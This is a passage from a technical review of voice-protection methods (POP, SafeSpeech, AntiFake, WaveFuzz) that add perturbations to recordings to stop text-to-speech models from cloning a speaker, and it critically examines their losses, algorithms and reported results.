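Their explanation is that several losses change the waveform in conflicting ways, so none of them falls much. Using a single loss also cut the time to alter a recording from 10.3 to 4.0 seconds.

The POP experiments gave more mixed results. For VITS on LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings, Zhang and colleagues got a WER of 116.1% with all the losses and 105.6% with the reconstruction loss alone. Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) was higher with the reconstruction loss alone, at 13.4 against 10.2. Speech is already unintelligible once WER passes 100%, so MCD is probably the better guide here, and it favours the single loss. Using only that loss cut the time per recording from 2.2 to 1.9 seconds,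 a much smaller saving than SafeSpeech's.

### Altering a patch or the whole recording

VITS trains its decoder on random 0.37-second windows, and POP exploits this by altering only one patch of each recording, at a fixed position such as the start. The idea comes from *PosCUDA* (Gokul and Dubnov, 2024), a method for making audio datasets unlearnable for classifiers. PosCUDA blurs a small patch of each recording and leaves the rest unchanged. Each class has its own blur, and the position of the patch depends on a private key for that class. A classifier trained on these recordings learns to associate the blur with the label.

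POP borrows only the restriction to a patch from *PosCUDA*. It uses optimised noise and no private key. The blurred patch in *PosCUDA* carries information about the label, whereas POP uses a patch because it is quicker to compute and harder to hear.

It also assumes a cooperative trainer. The 117 recordings of the single speaker average about eight seconds, so a patch the length of one training window covers less than 5% of each. A trainer who picks windows at random, as VITS normally does, will mostly train the decoder on clean speech. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two other designs:

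- **Random segment perturbation** picks a new position at every iteration and adjusts the noise there. It adapts expectation over transformation, a technique for making adversarial examples that survive changes such as rotation by optimising them over many random changes.
- **Entire segment perturbation** adjusts the noise on the whole recording at every iteration.

They fine-tuned VITS on each version twice, once using only the fixed patch and once using random windows:

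| Perturbation | Seconds per recording | WER, fixed patch | WER, random windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| POP, fixed patch | 1.9 | 109.6% | 63.0% |
| POP, random segments | 1.9 | 74.5% | 61.4% |
| POP, whole recording | 7.1 | 84.7% | 89.9% |

Only the last column resembles how someone would train a model in practice. In that setting, the fixed patch loses much of its effect, though it keeps more than one might expect for so little altered audio. This may be partly because VITS's posterior encoder processes the whole recording even when the decoder receives only a window.

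Random segments did no better than the fixed patch by WER, but they did better by MCD (10.1 against 7.7). One likely weakness is that their 200 iterations are spread across the recording. An eight-second recording holds about 22 windows, so each gets roughly nine adjustments, compared with 200 for the fixed patch. Altering the whole recording takes nearly four times as long, but it is the only design in the table that worked about equally well against both kinds of training.

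For GlowTTS, which trains on entire recordings, POP alters the whole recording, as does SafeSpeech. Zhang and colleagues also tested Patch-To-All as a baseline for SafeSpeech. It needs less computation because it computes noise on one fragment and applies that noise to the entire recording.

### What SafeSpeech adds

POP compares the surrogate's output with the clean recording. SafeSpeech compares it with the altered one, $x' = x + \delta$:

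$$L_{mel} = \|x'_{mel} - \hat{x}_{mel}\|_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the surrogate's output. This is closer to what happens in real fine-tuning, because the trainer only has the altered file and has to use it as the target. It also gives the perturbation another way to lower the loss. In POP, the perturbation can only change what the surrogate generates. In SafeSpeech it can also shift the recording itself towards what the surrogate already tends to generate. The general formulas in the SafeSpeech paper still show the clean $x$ as the target, but both the definition of the mel loss and the algorithm use $x'$.

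When Zhang and colleagues listened to models trained on audio altered with the mel loss alone, they could still make out some pronunciation, with fairly little background noise. They wanted the models to produce only noise. So they generated random Gaussian noise $z$, which sounds like steady hiss, and added two terms that pull the surrogate's output towards it:

$$L_{noise} = D_{KL}(\hat{m} \,\|\, m_z) + \|\hat{m} - m_z\|_1$$

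Here $\hat{m}$ and $m_z$ are the mel-spectrograms of the output and the noise. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To apply it to spectrograms, one has to treat the share of energy in each cell (one frequency band in one time slice) as a probability. If the output has shares $P_i$ and the noise has shares $Q_i$, then

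$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

If the noise were perfectly even over all $n$ cells, every $Q_i$ would be $1/n$ and the divergence would be $\log n - H(P)$, where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly its energy is spread. Lowering the divergence would then spread the energy more evenly, which would flatten the peaks and gaps that people use to tell speech sounds apart. Real noise is only roughly even, but the effect is much the same. The second term also matches the absolute energy in each cell, so it makes the output as loud as the noise as well as similar in shape.

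The combined objective is called Speech PErturbative Concealment (SPEC):

$$L_{SPEC} = L_{mel} + \beta L_{noise}, \qquad \beta = 10$$

The two terms in SPEC's loss conflict. $L_{mel}$ is low when the output matches the altered recording, which is still mostly speech, while $L_{noise}$ is low when the output sounds like hiss. With a weight of 10 on $L_{noise}$, SPEC is no longer error-minimising in Huang's sense, because a surrogate that outputs hiss when the target is speech has a high reconstruction loss.

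The developers ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Adding either noise term to the mel loss made the protection stronger, and using all three terms gave the highest WER and a speaker similarity of 0.21. The developers also tried fifteen values of $\beta$ between 0 and 100 and concluded that the exact setting matters little. That seems slightly overstated, since the fine-tuned model had an MCD of 11.4 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 15.1 at $\beta = 10$, compared with 5.2 after training on clean recordings.

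A further pair of terms tries to keep the altered recording pleasant to listen to:

$$L = L_{SPEC} + \alpha\,(L_{stoi} + L_{stft}), \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

$L_{stoi}$ comes from short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how well people can understand speech. It compares how the loudness of the clean and altered recordings rises and falls over short stretches. Because STOI only estimates intelligibility, it wouldn't penalise an annoying hiss that leaves the words clear. $L_{stft}$ is the distance between the two recordings' Fourier spectrograms, and it penalises changes whether or not people can hear them.

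The perceptual terms weaken the protection. At $\alpha = 0.05$, SNR rose from 16.0 to 17.8 dB, and the model fine-tuned on the recordings had a WER of 84.7% and an MCD of 12.5. SafeSpeech's headline result for the same model and dataset is a WER of 99.6% and an MCD of 14.8. It appears in the results table as SPEC, the name of the objective without the perceptual terms, so it was probably obtained without them. If so, the strongest protection and the best sound quality that SafeSpeech reports come from different versions of the method.

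### The SafeSpeech algorithm

Algorithm 1 in Zhang and colleagues combines these components. Its inputs are a recording, its transcript, a surrogate model, the Gaussian noise $z$ and the settings $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

- **Lines 1 and 2** fill $\delta$ with random values between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and add it to the recording to get $x'$.
- **Line 3** starts a loop that runs for a set number of passes.
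- **Line 4** gives the surrogate the spectrogram of $x'$ and the transcript, and collects the audio it generates.
- **Line 5** computes the mel loss between that audio and $x'$.
- **Line 6** computes the two noise terms.
- **Lines 7 to 10** add up the weighted losses to get a total, $C$. The perceptual terms go in only if the user has switched them on.
- **Line 11** updates the perturbation.
- **Line 12** adds the new perturbation to the original recording, and the loop begins again.
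- **Line 13** evaluates the result, so that the user can raise $\epsilon$ or the number of passes if the protection is too weak.

The surrogate's weights never change, so SafeSpeech, like POP, has dropped Huang's outer loop.

Line 11 contains what looks like a mistake. The paper prints the update as

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Clamp}\big(-\text{sign}(\nabla_x C),\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\big).$$

Unlike the PGD rule used for POP, this rule includes neither a step size nor the previous value of $\delta$. The sign function returns only −1, 0 or 1, and clamping turns these into $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$. If followed literally, the rule would replace the perturbation on every pass with one that is $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$ at each sample, except in the rare case where the gradient is exactly zero.

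The paper's own measurements suggest that the software does something else. If every one of a recording's $N$ samples changes by exactly $\epsilon$, then the perturbation's total energy is $N\epsilon^2$ whichever directions the samples move in, and

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{N\epsilon^2}.$$

This doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so turning on the perceptual terms could not make the noise quieter. Yet SNR rose by 1.8 dB when the developers turned them on. Most likely they used ordinary PGD and shortened the formula in print. The official instructions for reproducing the experiments, also by Zhang and colleagues, give the command that generates the perturbations but no formula or step size. Anyone reimplementing SafeSpeech should take the update from the released code, not the printed algorithm.

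### Time and hardware

The times per recording given so far, 1.9 to 7.1 seconds for POP on VITS and 4.0 seconds for SafeSpeech's mel loss, were all measured on an NVIDIA A800, a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory. The full SafeSpeech procedure is slower. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes 25 minutes to protect their LibriTTS recordings, including the time to run a language model over the transcripts. There are at most 134 recordings, totalling about ten minutes of speech, so each takes at least 11 seconds on average. They recommend a card with 80 GB or more, which very few people who post videos have at home.

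Line 13 of the algorithm adds to the time required. The user can only find out how well a perturbation works by fine-tuning a model on the altered recordings, then listening to its output or measuring it. By the same estimates, each new setting takes another 20 minutes for fine-tuning and 10 for evaluation.

Reusing one perturbation across a speaker's recordings saves time. Zhang and colleagues generated one from a single recording, using the lighter MB-iSTFT-VITS as the surrogate, and trimmed or padded it to fit the speaker's other recordings. In a live test with the same surrogate, generating a perturbation took 10.6 seconds. A model fine-tuned on recordings that shared one perturbation had a WER of 72.5%, compared with 124.1% when each recording had its own.

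## How much worse does the trained model become?

To measure the damage, researchers fine-tune one copy of a text-to-speech model on clean recordings and another on altered ones, then have both read the same sentences. In the experiments most favourable to the defender, the copy trained on altered recordings produces almost nothing but noise. Under more ordinary training conditions, the damage varies a lot, and with at least one model the speech stays mostly understandable.

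### POP against two controls

For POP, Zhang and colleagues started with MB-iSTFT-VITS, VITS and GlowTTS models, each already trained on one English voice. They tested GlowTTS with two vocoders, WaveGlow and HiFi-GAN. From LibriTTS, they used recordings of the 50 speakers whose voices were closest to the one the models had been trained on, which probably made cloning easier. From CMU ARCTIC, which has shorter sentences, they used 300 recordings from each of 18 speakers. They trained on 80% of each set and tested on the rest.

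Each set came in four versions: clean, with random noise, with error-minimising noise computed from all of the model's losses, and with POP. These are the word error rates (WER) on LibriTTS, in per cent, when the defender computed the noise on the same model that the trainer then fine-tuned:

| Fine-tuned model | Clean | Random noise | Noise from all losses | POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21.9 | 32.6 | 99.7 | 127.3 |
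| VITS | 27.0 | 41.8 | 116.1 | 105.6 |
| GlowTTS with WaveGlow | 31.7 | 39.9 | 102.6 | 109.8 |
| GlowTTS with HiFi-GAN | 31.0 | 36.6 | 98.7 | 100.7 |

The rise from 21.9% to 127.3% is POP's main result. When two scores are both above 100%, the difference between them is little help in judging which audio is worse, because hardly any of the words are right in either case.

Random noise raised WER by only 6 to 15 points, so most of the damage comes from how the noise is designed rather than from training on noisier recordings. The control is imperfect, because the random noise may well have been quieter than POP's. Both had the same limit $\epsilon$, but optimised noise tends to push many samples up to that limit, while most values of Gaussian noise lie near zero.

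On CMU ARCTIC, WER was between 19.0% and 34.8% with clean recordings, and POP raised it to between 84.5% and 100.8%. POP's advantage over noise from all the losses was less consistent on this dataset. With MB-iSTFT-VITS, POP reached 97.7% and the other noise 59.3%, but with GlowTTS and HiFi-GAN, POP reached 84.5% and the other noise 88.0%.

### The condition behind the headline figure

The POP figures for VITS and MB-iSTFT-VITS come from training on exactly the patch that carries the noise. In the single-speaker test, training on random windows instead lowered the WER of VITS from 109.6% to 63.0% with POP, and from 97.0% to 57.0% with noise from all the losses. Altering the whole recording with POP gave a WER of 89.9%, which is the fairest single measure of POP's effect on VITS.

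Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the random-window test with MB-iSTFT-VITS or with the 50-speaker set, so there is no realistic counterpart to the 127.3% figure. The drop on VITS suggests that it would be much lower.

The patch looked even weaker in a later experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues used their own earlier methods as baselines for E2E-VGuard, with conventional training settings and transcripts from a speech recogniser. VITS fine-tuned on recordings with the POP patch had a WER of 13.3%, compared with 7.8% for clean recordings, and a speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.685, compared with 0.710. The patch therefore had little effect on either measure. Altering the whole recording raised WER to 55.8% and lowered SIM to 0.149, so the clone was partly understandable but no longer resembled the speaker.

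Absolute WERs aren't comparable across these papers. VITS fine-tuned on clean LibriTTS speech scored 27.0% in the main POP experiment, 20.2% in the SafeSpeech experiments and 7.8% in the E2E-VGuard experiments. The useful comparison is between models trained on clean and altered recordings within the same paper.

### How well POP transfers

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues computed noise on MB-iSTFT-VITS and fine-tuned the other models on the altered recordings. The resulting WERs, in per cent, were:

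| Fine-tuned model | LibriTTS, POP | LibriTTS, all losses | CMU ARCTIC, POP | CMU ARCTIC, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITS | 124.0 | 106.8 | 101.6 | 105.6 |
| GlowTTS with WaveGlow | 81.1 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| GlowTTS with HiFi-GAN | 75.9 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 72.8 |

Transferred noise worked about as well on VITS as noise computed on VITS itself, but this is a weak test because the noise came from a closely related model. The effect was smaller on GlowTTS, which has a different design. With WaveGlow on LibriTTS, for example, POP noise computed on GlowTTS produced a WER of 109.8%, while transferred POP noise produced 81.1%, still far above the 31.7% for clean recordings.

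POP's rationale implies that noise relying on losses GlowTTS lacks should transfer badly to it. On LibriTTS, POP did transfer better than noise from all the losses, but on CMU ARCTIC the all-loss noise did more damage to GlowTTS with both vocoders. It also produced higher mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) there (10.4 against 9.3 with WaveGlow). These results therefore don't establish that using a single loss improves transfer.

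### SafeSpeech on five models

SafeSpeech alters the whole recording, so it doesn't depend on where the trainer crops. Zhang and colleagues computed the noise on BERT-VITS2 and fine-tuned five models on the results, which makes four of the five rows below a test of transfer. LibriTTS here means 134 recordings of one woman, about ten minutes in all. CMU ARCTIC means 100 recordings from each of 18 speakers. The first number in each cell is for clean recordings and the second for altered ones:

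| Fine-tuned model | LibriTTS, WER (%) | LibriTTS, SIM | CMU ARCTIC, WER (%) | CMU ARCTIC, SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 24.0 → 99.6 | 0.604 → 0.204 | 21.7 → 80.3 | 0.658 → 0.273 |
| StyleTTS2 | 23.5 → 57.7 | 0.587 → −0.011 | 6.7 → 17.0 | 0.561 → 0.267 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21.3 → 94.7 | 0.668 → 0.172 | 9.7 → 54.8 | 0.588 → 0.206 |
| VITS | 20.2 → 93.3 | 0.652 → 0.178 | 12.5 → 72.9 | 0.626 → 0.243 |
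| GlowTTS | 30.7 → 102.4 | 0.466 → 0.081 | 30.2 → 96.3 | 0.425 → 0.069 |

On LibriTTS, the method works as intended. Four of the five models get nearly every word wrong, and none reaches the SIM of 0.25 that counts as a successful clone. BERT-VITS2's output was about as bad as before any fine-tuning. Random noise of the same maximum size left BERT-VITS2 with a WER of 27.7% and a SIM of 0.472, so noise alone accounts for about a third of the lost similarity but almost none of the lost intelligibility.

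GlowTTS is a poor test of SafeSpeech because almost any noise damages it. Random noise raised its WER on LibriTTS to 49.7%, and noise from Fowl's error-maximising method raised it to 94.8%. BERT-VITS2 separates the methods better. Its WER was 99.6% with SafeSpeech, well above the 57.7% with Fowl's noise and the 59.0% with the Patch-To-All baseline.

The effect is weaker on CMU ARCTIC for every model in the table. CMU ARCTIC has more speakers, shorter sentences and about nine times as much speech as the other set, and the models were trained on it for 200 passes instead of 100. It's hard to say which of these differences matters.

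The poisoning failed most clearly against StyleTTS2, which generates speech with a diffusion model. WER on CMU ARCTIC rose from 6.7% to 17.0%, so the recogniser still got most words right. Random noise alone raised WER to 10.5%, over a third of that increase. SIM was 0.267, just above the threshold for a successful clone. MCD more than doubled, from 5.1 to 12.3, so the speech must have sounded quite different from the real recordings.

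SafeSpeech's much better result against StyleTTS2 on LibriTTS may not be reliable either. In the E2E-VGuard experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on LibriTTS recordings altered with SafeSpeech and got a WER of 5.2% and a SIM of 0.366, compared with 57.7% and −0.011 in the SafeSpeech paper. The later experiment trained for 50 passes instead of 100 and used transcripts from a speech recogniser, but neither change obviously explains such a large difference. VITS failed both times, with a WER of 105.5% and a SIM of 0.180 in the later experiment. The noise was also louder in that experiment, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.6 dB instead of 16 to 18 dB. That should have helped the defender, so the StyleTTS2 result is more worrying and the VITS result is a weaker confirmation than it seems.

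Some SIM values in the table are too close to the 0.25 threshold to classify reliably. The table has no error bars, but Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on LibriTTS in several other experiments with apparently the same settings. In one of them, WER was 95.3% and SIM was 0.149, compared with 99.6% and 0.204 in the table. If SIM can move by 0.05 between runs, then the CMU ARCTIC values of 0.243 for VITS and 0.273 for BERT-VITS2 aren't reliably on opposite sides of the threshold. The LibriTTS test set is also small, with about 26 recordings (a fifth of 134).

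Another experiment used MB-iSTFT-VITS as the surrogate. Fine-tuning the same model gave a WER of 124.1%, about 30 points higher than with noise transferred from BERT-VITS2, and 3.8% of the test sentences passed the similarity threshold, which is consistent with one sentence out of 26. Noise from MB-iSTFT-VITS also transferred to BERT-VITS2, where it gave a WER of 93.6%, slightly below the 99.6% from BERT-VITS2's own noise. A defender can therefore use MB-iSTFT-VITS, the lighter model, without losing much, at least within the VITS family.

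### What listeners made of the speech

A speech recogniser can fail on speech that a person would still understand, so both papers also include human evaluations. For POP, Zhang and colleagues collected 61 valid questionnaires from 73 participants, who rated synthetic speech from 0 to 5. On LibriTTS, the clean version of MB-iSTFT-VITS scored 4.50, close to the 4.71 for real recordings. The random-noise version scored 3.44 and the POP version 0.18. The POP version of VITS scored 0.13. These ratings are for models trained on the fixed patch, so they have the same weakness as the headline WER.

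The listener ratings for GlowTTS favour POP less clearly. With HiFi-GAN on CMU ARCTIC, the model scored 1.45 with POP, 1.45 with noise from all the losses, and 1.58 with random noise. Listeners apparently disliked the POP and random-noise versions about equally, but the WERs were 84.5% with POP and 39.0% with random noise. The speech recogniser could still make out most of the words in the random-noise version, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that the words are lost.

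For SafeSpeech, Zhang and colleagues had 80 people rate real and synthetic speech. BERT-VITS2 was the paper's main model, but the description of the study doesn't specify which model produced the synthetic clips. Real recordings scored 4.76 and the clean clone 4.68, so people could barely tell the difference in quality. Patch-To-All lowered the score to 2.01 and SafeSpeech to 1.07. On this scale, 1 means "very hard to understand" and 0 means completely inaudible.

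Participants heard only two clips per method in the POP study and three in the SafeSpeech study. The confidence intervals, such as 1.07 ± 0.16, account for disagreement among listeners but not for how the scores might change with different clips.

Neither study asked directly whether people could follow the words. Zhang and colleagues did so in a 36-person study for E2E-VGuard. Participants heard a synthetic clip, saw the sentence it was supposed to contain and judged whether the two matched:

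| Method used on the training recordings | Quality (0 to 5) | Audio judged to match the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 100% |
| AntiFake | 2.06 | 99.1% |
| POP, whole recording | 0.85 | 89.8% |

Speech with a quality score of 0.85 sounds terrible, yet listeners matched it to its text 89.8% of the time. This figure overstates how much they would have understood without the text, which a fraud victim on the phone wouldn't have, because seeing the sentence makes noisy speech far easier to follow. But the result does show that a quality rating near zero doesn't mean listeners couldn't understand the speech. The POP and SafeSpeech studies measured only the quality ratings.

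### Do adversarial examples fail under fine-tuning?

One of Zhang and colleagues' main arguments for SafeSpeech is that older voice protection methods based on adversarial examples, such as AntiFake and AttackVC, "cannot withstand fine-tuning techniques". Their results support this for AttackVC. All five models fine-tuned on LibriTTS recordings treated with AttackVC still passed the similarity threshold, with similarity scores (SIM) from 0.289 to 0.638.

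AntiFake's results contradict the claim. SIM fell to 0.254 on BERT-VITS2, 0.214 on StyleTTS2, 0.234 on MB-iSTFT-VITS, 0.221 on VITS and 0.090 on GlowTTS. Four of the five models failed to clone the voice, and BERT-VITS2 only just succeeded. AntiFake also lowered similarity more than the three training-stage baselines taken from image research on every model, and only SafeSpeech did better.

One plausible reason is that a model fine-tuned on AntiFake's recordings learns the shifted voice. If so, recordings designed to fool an already trained model also make a model learn the wrong thing when it trains on them, much as Fowl's adversarial images did.

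AntiFake's main disadvantage is that it does less to make the cloned speech unintelligible. WER was between 42.9% and 63.6% on four of the models, roughly double or triple the clean figures but well below SafeSpeech's on all but one of them. In the E2E-VGuard experiments, too, AntiFake left StyleTTS2 with a WER of only 3.6%, and listeners almost always matched the speech to its text, although the SIM of 0.283 indicates that the voice was a fairly poor match for the original speaker.

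Whether that counts as failure depends on the defender's goal. Someone who fears that a fraudster will call their parents using a clone of their voice mostly needs the clone to stop sounding like them. AntiFake isn't enough for SafeSpeech's wider goal of leaving the fraudster no usable voice at all. The comparison is also incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues tested AntiFake on the single LibriTTS speaker but not on CMU ARCTIC, where SafeSpeech was weaker.

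### Does the damage spread to other voices?

A trainer may collect recordings from many people, only one of whom has altered theirs. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 738 recordings from five LibriTTS speakers. They altered all 108 recordings of one speaker (14.6% of the set) and fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on all 738.

The model failed on the altered speaker despite also being trained on clean recordings of four other speakers. Its word error rate (WER) for the altered speaker was 108.3%, and its speaker similarity (SIM) was 0.221. The altered recordings did not obviously harm its output for the four clean speakers, which had a WER of 16.5% and a SIM of 0.686. Huang's face-recognition experiment had a similar outcome.

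The separation makes sense because a multi-speaker TTS model receives the speaker's identity along with the text. It can learn that one speaker sounds like noise, just as it learns that another has a deep voice, without applying the noise to other speakers.

The experiment lacks a control with the same five speakers and no alterations, which would have been easy to add. Without it, a small loss for the clean speakers would go unnoticed. Their 16.5% is better than the 24.0% that BERT-VITS2 scored after fine-tuning on the single clean speaker, but the voices and sentences were different. The experiment also tested only one altered speaker, one model and one mixing ratio.

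An older method had a broader effect, although on a different kind of model. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *WaveFuzz*, tried to protect voices from speech classifiers, which recognise who is speaking or which command someone gave. Many of these classifiers don't work on the waveform directly. They first reduce it to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the shape of the spectrum. WaveFuzz looks for a perturbation that changes the MFCCs a lot and the waveform only a little:

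$$\min_{\delta}\ -\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|_2 + \alpha\|\delta\|_2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

Here $M$ computes the MFCCs. The first term rewards distance between the old and new features, and the second penalises loud noise. The procedure stops once the features have moved far enough. Ge and colleagues used a surrogate classifier to choose that distance, but the optimisation itself does not need one.

When four classifiers were trained from scratch with 10% of the training data altered, their accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, three pretrained classifiers were fine-tuned, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The largest drop was 30.3 points, for VggVox, a speaker-recognition model. The paper is ambiguous about what the 10% refers to in the second experiment, but the fine-tuning set seems to have contained only altered recordings, equal in number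 to 10% of the clean ones. If so, the 6.1-point drop is the better guide to what happens when altered recordings make up a small part of the training set.

Ge and colleagues used a better noise control than the POP experiments did, matching its signal-to-noise ratio to WaveFuzz's. With 10% altered data, a command-recognition network lost 14.4 points after fine-tuning on WaveFuzz recordings and 3.6 points with random noise. When trained from scratch, the same network lost 6.6 points with WaveFuzz and 2.3 with random noise. WaveFuzz's noise is loud, though, with signal-to-noise ratios of about 4 to 11 dB.

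The smaller drops may be chance. In one run, adding random noise to 5% of the recordings *raised* VggVox's accuracy by 2.8 points, so the 2.5-point drop for ResNet-18, another speaker-recognition model, is unconvincing. WaveFuzz had almost no effect on Kaldi, a speech-recognition system that transcribes full sentences. Kaldi's WER rose by 0.42% with 10% altered data and fell slightly with 0.5%.

WaveFuzz and SafeSpeech therefore report different results on how far the damage spreads, but their experiments measured different things. WaveFuzz altered a share of the whole training set and reported one accuracy for the whole test set, without separating people with altered recordings from people without. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the speakers or commands in the altered recordings, which would make the two results less different than they look.

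### Is it data poisoning?

Zhang and colleagues call both POP and SafeSpeech "clean-label and triggerless" poisoning, but in the SafeSpeech paper they also argue that their method differs from data poisoning. They say a poisoner alters part of a dataset to ruin the whole model, including what it learned from data the trainer was entitled to use. SafeSpeech should degrade the model's output only for the protected voice, and they cite the five-speaker experiment as evidence.

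That definition of poisoning is narrower than the usual one. Kamel and colleagues divide data poisoning into untargeted attacks, which degrade overall performance, and targeted attacks, which make a model fail on a specific target but otherwise work normally. A method that ruins one voice and leaves four others intact looks more like a targeted attack, so it still counts as poisoning despite the limited damage. They classify unlearnable examples as untargeted poisoning, alongside WaveFuzz. That fits a dataset in which every item carries noise, but not the mixed-speaker result.

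Their formal definition shows where the two sides differ:

$$\max_{D_p}\ A(\theta^*, D_{val}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c \cup D_p} L(f_\theta(x),y), \quad |D_p| \le \rho\,|D_c|$$

The poisoner chooses the poisoned data $D_p$. The trainer then finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss on the clean data $D_c$ and the poisoned data together. $A$ measures how badly the model does on evaluation data $D_{val}$, and $\rho$ limits the ratio of poisoned to clean data.

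The formula doesn't specify whose speech belongs in $D_{val}$. If $D_{val}$ contains only the protected speaker's clean speech, the five-speaker experiment fits the definition, with 108 poisoned recordings and 630 clean ones, or $\rho$ of about 0.17. If it must contain everyone's speech, SafeSpeech hardly counts as an attack. The main POP and SafeSpeech experiments also fit the formula badly, because every training recording contained noise. This left $D_c$ empty, so no value of $\rho$ allows any poisoned data.

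SafeSpeech counts as poisoning under NIST's simpler definition, whatever the motive, because it modifies training samples. Researchers who care more about the purpose use other terms for such methods. Jin and colleagues class POP as a "proactive" defence and compare such methods to vaccinating a speaker's audio before release.

The choice of word matters most to people who train speech models with permission. If altered uploads damaged every voice in a dataset, protecting one person would harm speakers who had agreed to take part and anyone relying on the resulting model. The five-speaker experiment suggests this doesn't happen when about one recording in seven is altered. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a mixed set in which most speakers had altered their recordings.

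## Why does the altered audio damage a model that generates speech?

In image classification, the leading explanation for unlearnable examples is that the noise gives the model a shortcut to the label. This doesn't directly apply to a TTS model, which has no label to predict. It receives the text and the speaker's identity as inputs and has to reproduce a whole recording, and no single cue is enough for that. When all the recordings come from one speaker, there are also no classes to tell apart.

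The altered recording is both input and target in training, so the noise is part of what a TTS model is supposed to reproduce. The user supplies the speaker's identity every time the model generates speech, so if training has tied that identity to the noise, the noise could come back every time. By contrast, a classifier trained on altered images fails because clean test images lack the noise it learned to use as a cue.

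The papers on POP and SafeSpeech give two explanations of why the methods work that don't fit together well. In the SafeSpeech paper, Zhang and colleagues write that the perturbation lowers the error until there is "nothing" to learn, but also that they want the model to learn the perturbation instead of the speech.

### Four explanations

- **Little is left to learn.** The noise lowers the training loss, so the gradients are small and the weights barely change. The loss should be low from the start, and the model should end up close to where it began.
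- **The model learns the noise.** It reproduces the altered recordings faithfully, noise included. Its speech should be about as noisy as the recordings.
- **The encoder misreads the audio.** The noise shifts the latent vectors far more than it changes the sound. The model then ties the text and the speaker's identity to the wrong latent vectors. It should be able to rebuild its training recordings but fail when it has only text.
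- **Fine-tuning fails to move the model.** The weights stay near their starting values for whatever reason, such as gradients that conflict from one recording to the next. The model should sound as it did before fine-tuning.

### How far a small perturbation can change the loss

The first explanation suits classifiers better than speech models, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose one value in the speech model's output is 0.5 away from its target, and the perturbation brings the target closer by 0.031, the usual limit of 8/255. With a squared loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$, the gradient equals the residual $r$, so it falls by about 6%, from 0.5 to 0.469. In the earlier classifier example, the cue made the gradient about 75 times smaller.

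VITS uses an L1 reconstruction loss, $|r|$, where $r$ is the residual. The slope of this loss is 1 or −1 however large the residual is, so bringing the target closer doesn't shrink the gradient.

In practice, the loss compares mel-spectrograms and not waveforms, and TTS models usually take the logarithm of each band first. Suppose the noise adds 0.03 to the magnitude of every band. A loud band with magnitude 1 and a quiet one with magnitude 0.001 then change by

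$$\ln\frac{1.03}{1} \approx 0.03 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.031}{0.001} \approx 3.4.$$

The same noise changes the quiet band more than 100 times as much as the loud one. If 30% of the cells in a spectrogram are that quiet and the rest are loud, the quiet cells account for 98% of the total change. Faint noise can therefore change the training target a lot, mostly in pauses and in frequency bands where the voice has little energy.

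This may help explain why the mel loss on SafeSpeech's surrogate fell so far during optimisation. Even after such a drop, an L1 loss gives each cell a gradient of the same size. The gradients can partly cancel if the output is too loud in some cells and too quiet in others, so a low loss may slow learning, but not as much as in a classifier that is already confident, where learning nearly stops. BERT-VITS2 also has seven other losses, which hardly fell during the optimisation, so the model still had plenty to learn from them.

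The logarithm alone can't explain the damage, because random noise fills in the quiet bands too. In the POP experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on randomly noisy recordings produced some background sound but pronounced words about as clearly as models trained on clean recordings.

### Did fine-tuning move the model?

SafeSpeech's experiments with BERT-VITS2 and the single LibriTTS speaker include a test of the model before any fine-tuning. The table compares it with fine-tuned versions:

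| Recordings used for fine-tuning | MCD | WER (%) | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 14.9 | 100.0 | 0.049 |
| Clean | 5.2 | 24.0 | 0.604 |
| Random noise | 5.4 | 27.7 | 0.472 |
| Fowl's noise | 10.5 | 57.7 | 0.322 |
| Error-minimising, all losses | 10.3 | 72.4 | – |
| Error-minimising, mel loss only | 10.7 | 81.5 | – |
| SafeSpeech | 14.8 | 99.6 | 0.204 |

Fine-tuning on SafeSpeech's recordings probably changed the model somewhat, even though the first and last rows have nearly the same MCD and WER. Similarity to the speaker rose from 0.049 to 0.204, and two unintelligible outputs can have the same MCD and WER without sounding alike. The untuned model is also a poor reference point. Zhang and colleagues explain that its weights did not load completely, because the released model was trained on many speakers and they had set it up for one. Part of the network was therefore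 probably random, and they say that its output was not audible until they fine-tuned it.

The evidence from the other four models in the SafeSpeech experiments is clearer. VITS, MB-iSTFT-VITS, GlowTTS and StyleTTS2 all started from weights trained on LJSpeech, a set of recordings of one English speaker. Kim and colleagues' listeners found VITS almost as natural as the real recordings of that speaker. After fine-tuning on altered recordings, VITS and MB-iSTFT-VITS got nearly every word wrong, whereas unchanged models would still have read text clearly. Unchanged models should also have sounded somewhat like the target speaker, because Zhang and colleagues chose the LibriTTS speaker whose voice was closest to LJSpeech's.

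So the altered recordings destroyed the models' existing ability to generate speech. A model can't lose that ability if its weights barely change, which counts against the explanations that little is left to learn and that fine-tuning fails to change the model. This argument assumes that the LJSpeech weights loaded properly. Testing the models on the same sentences before fine-tuning would have shown whether they did.

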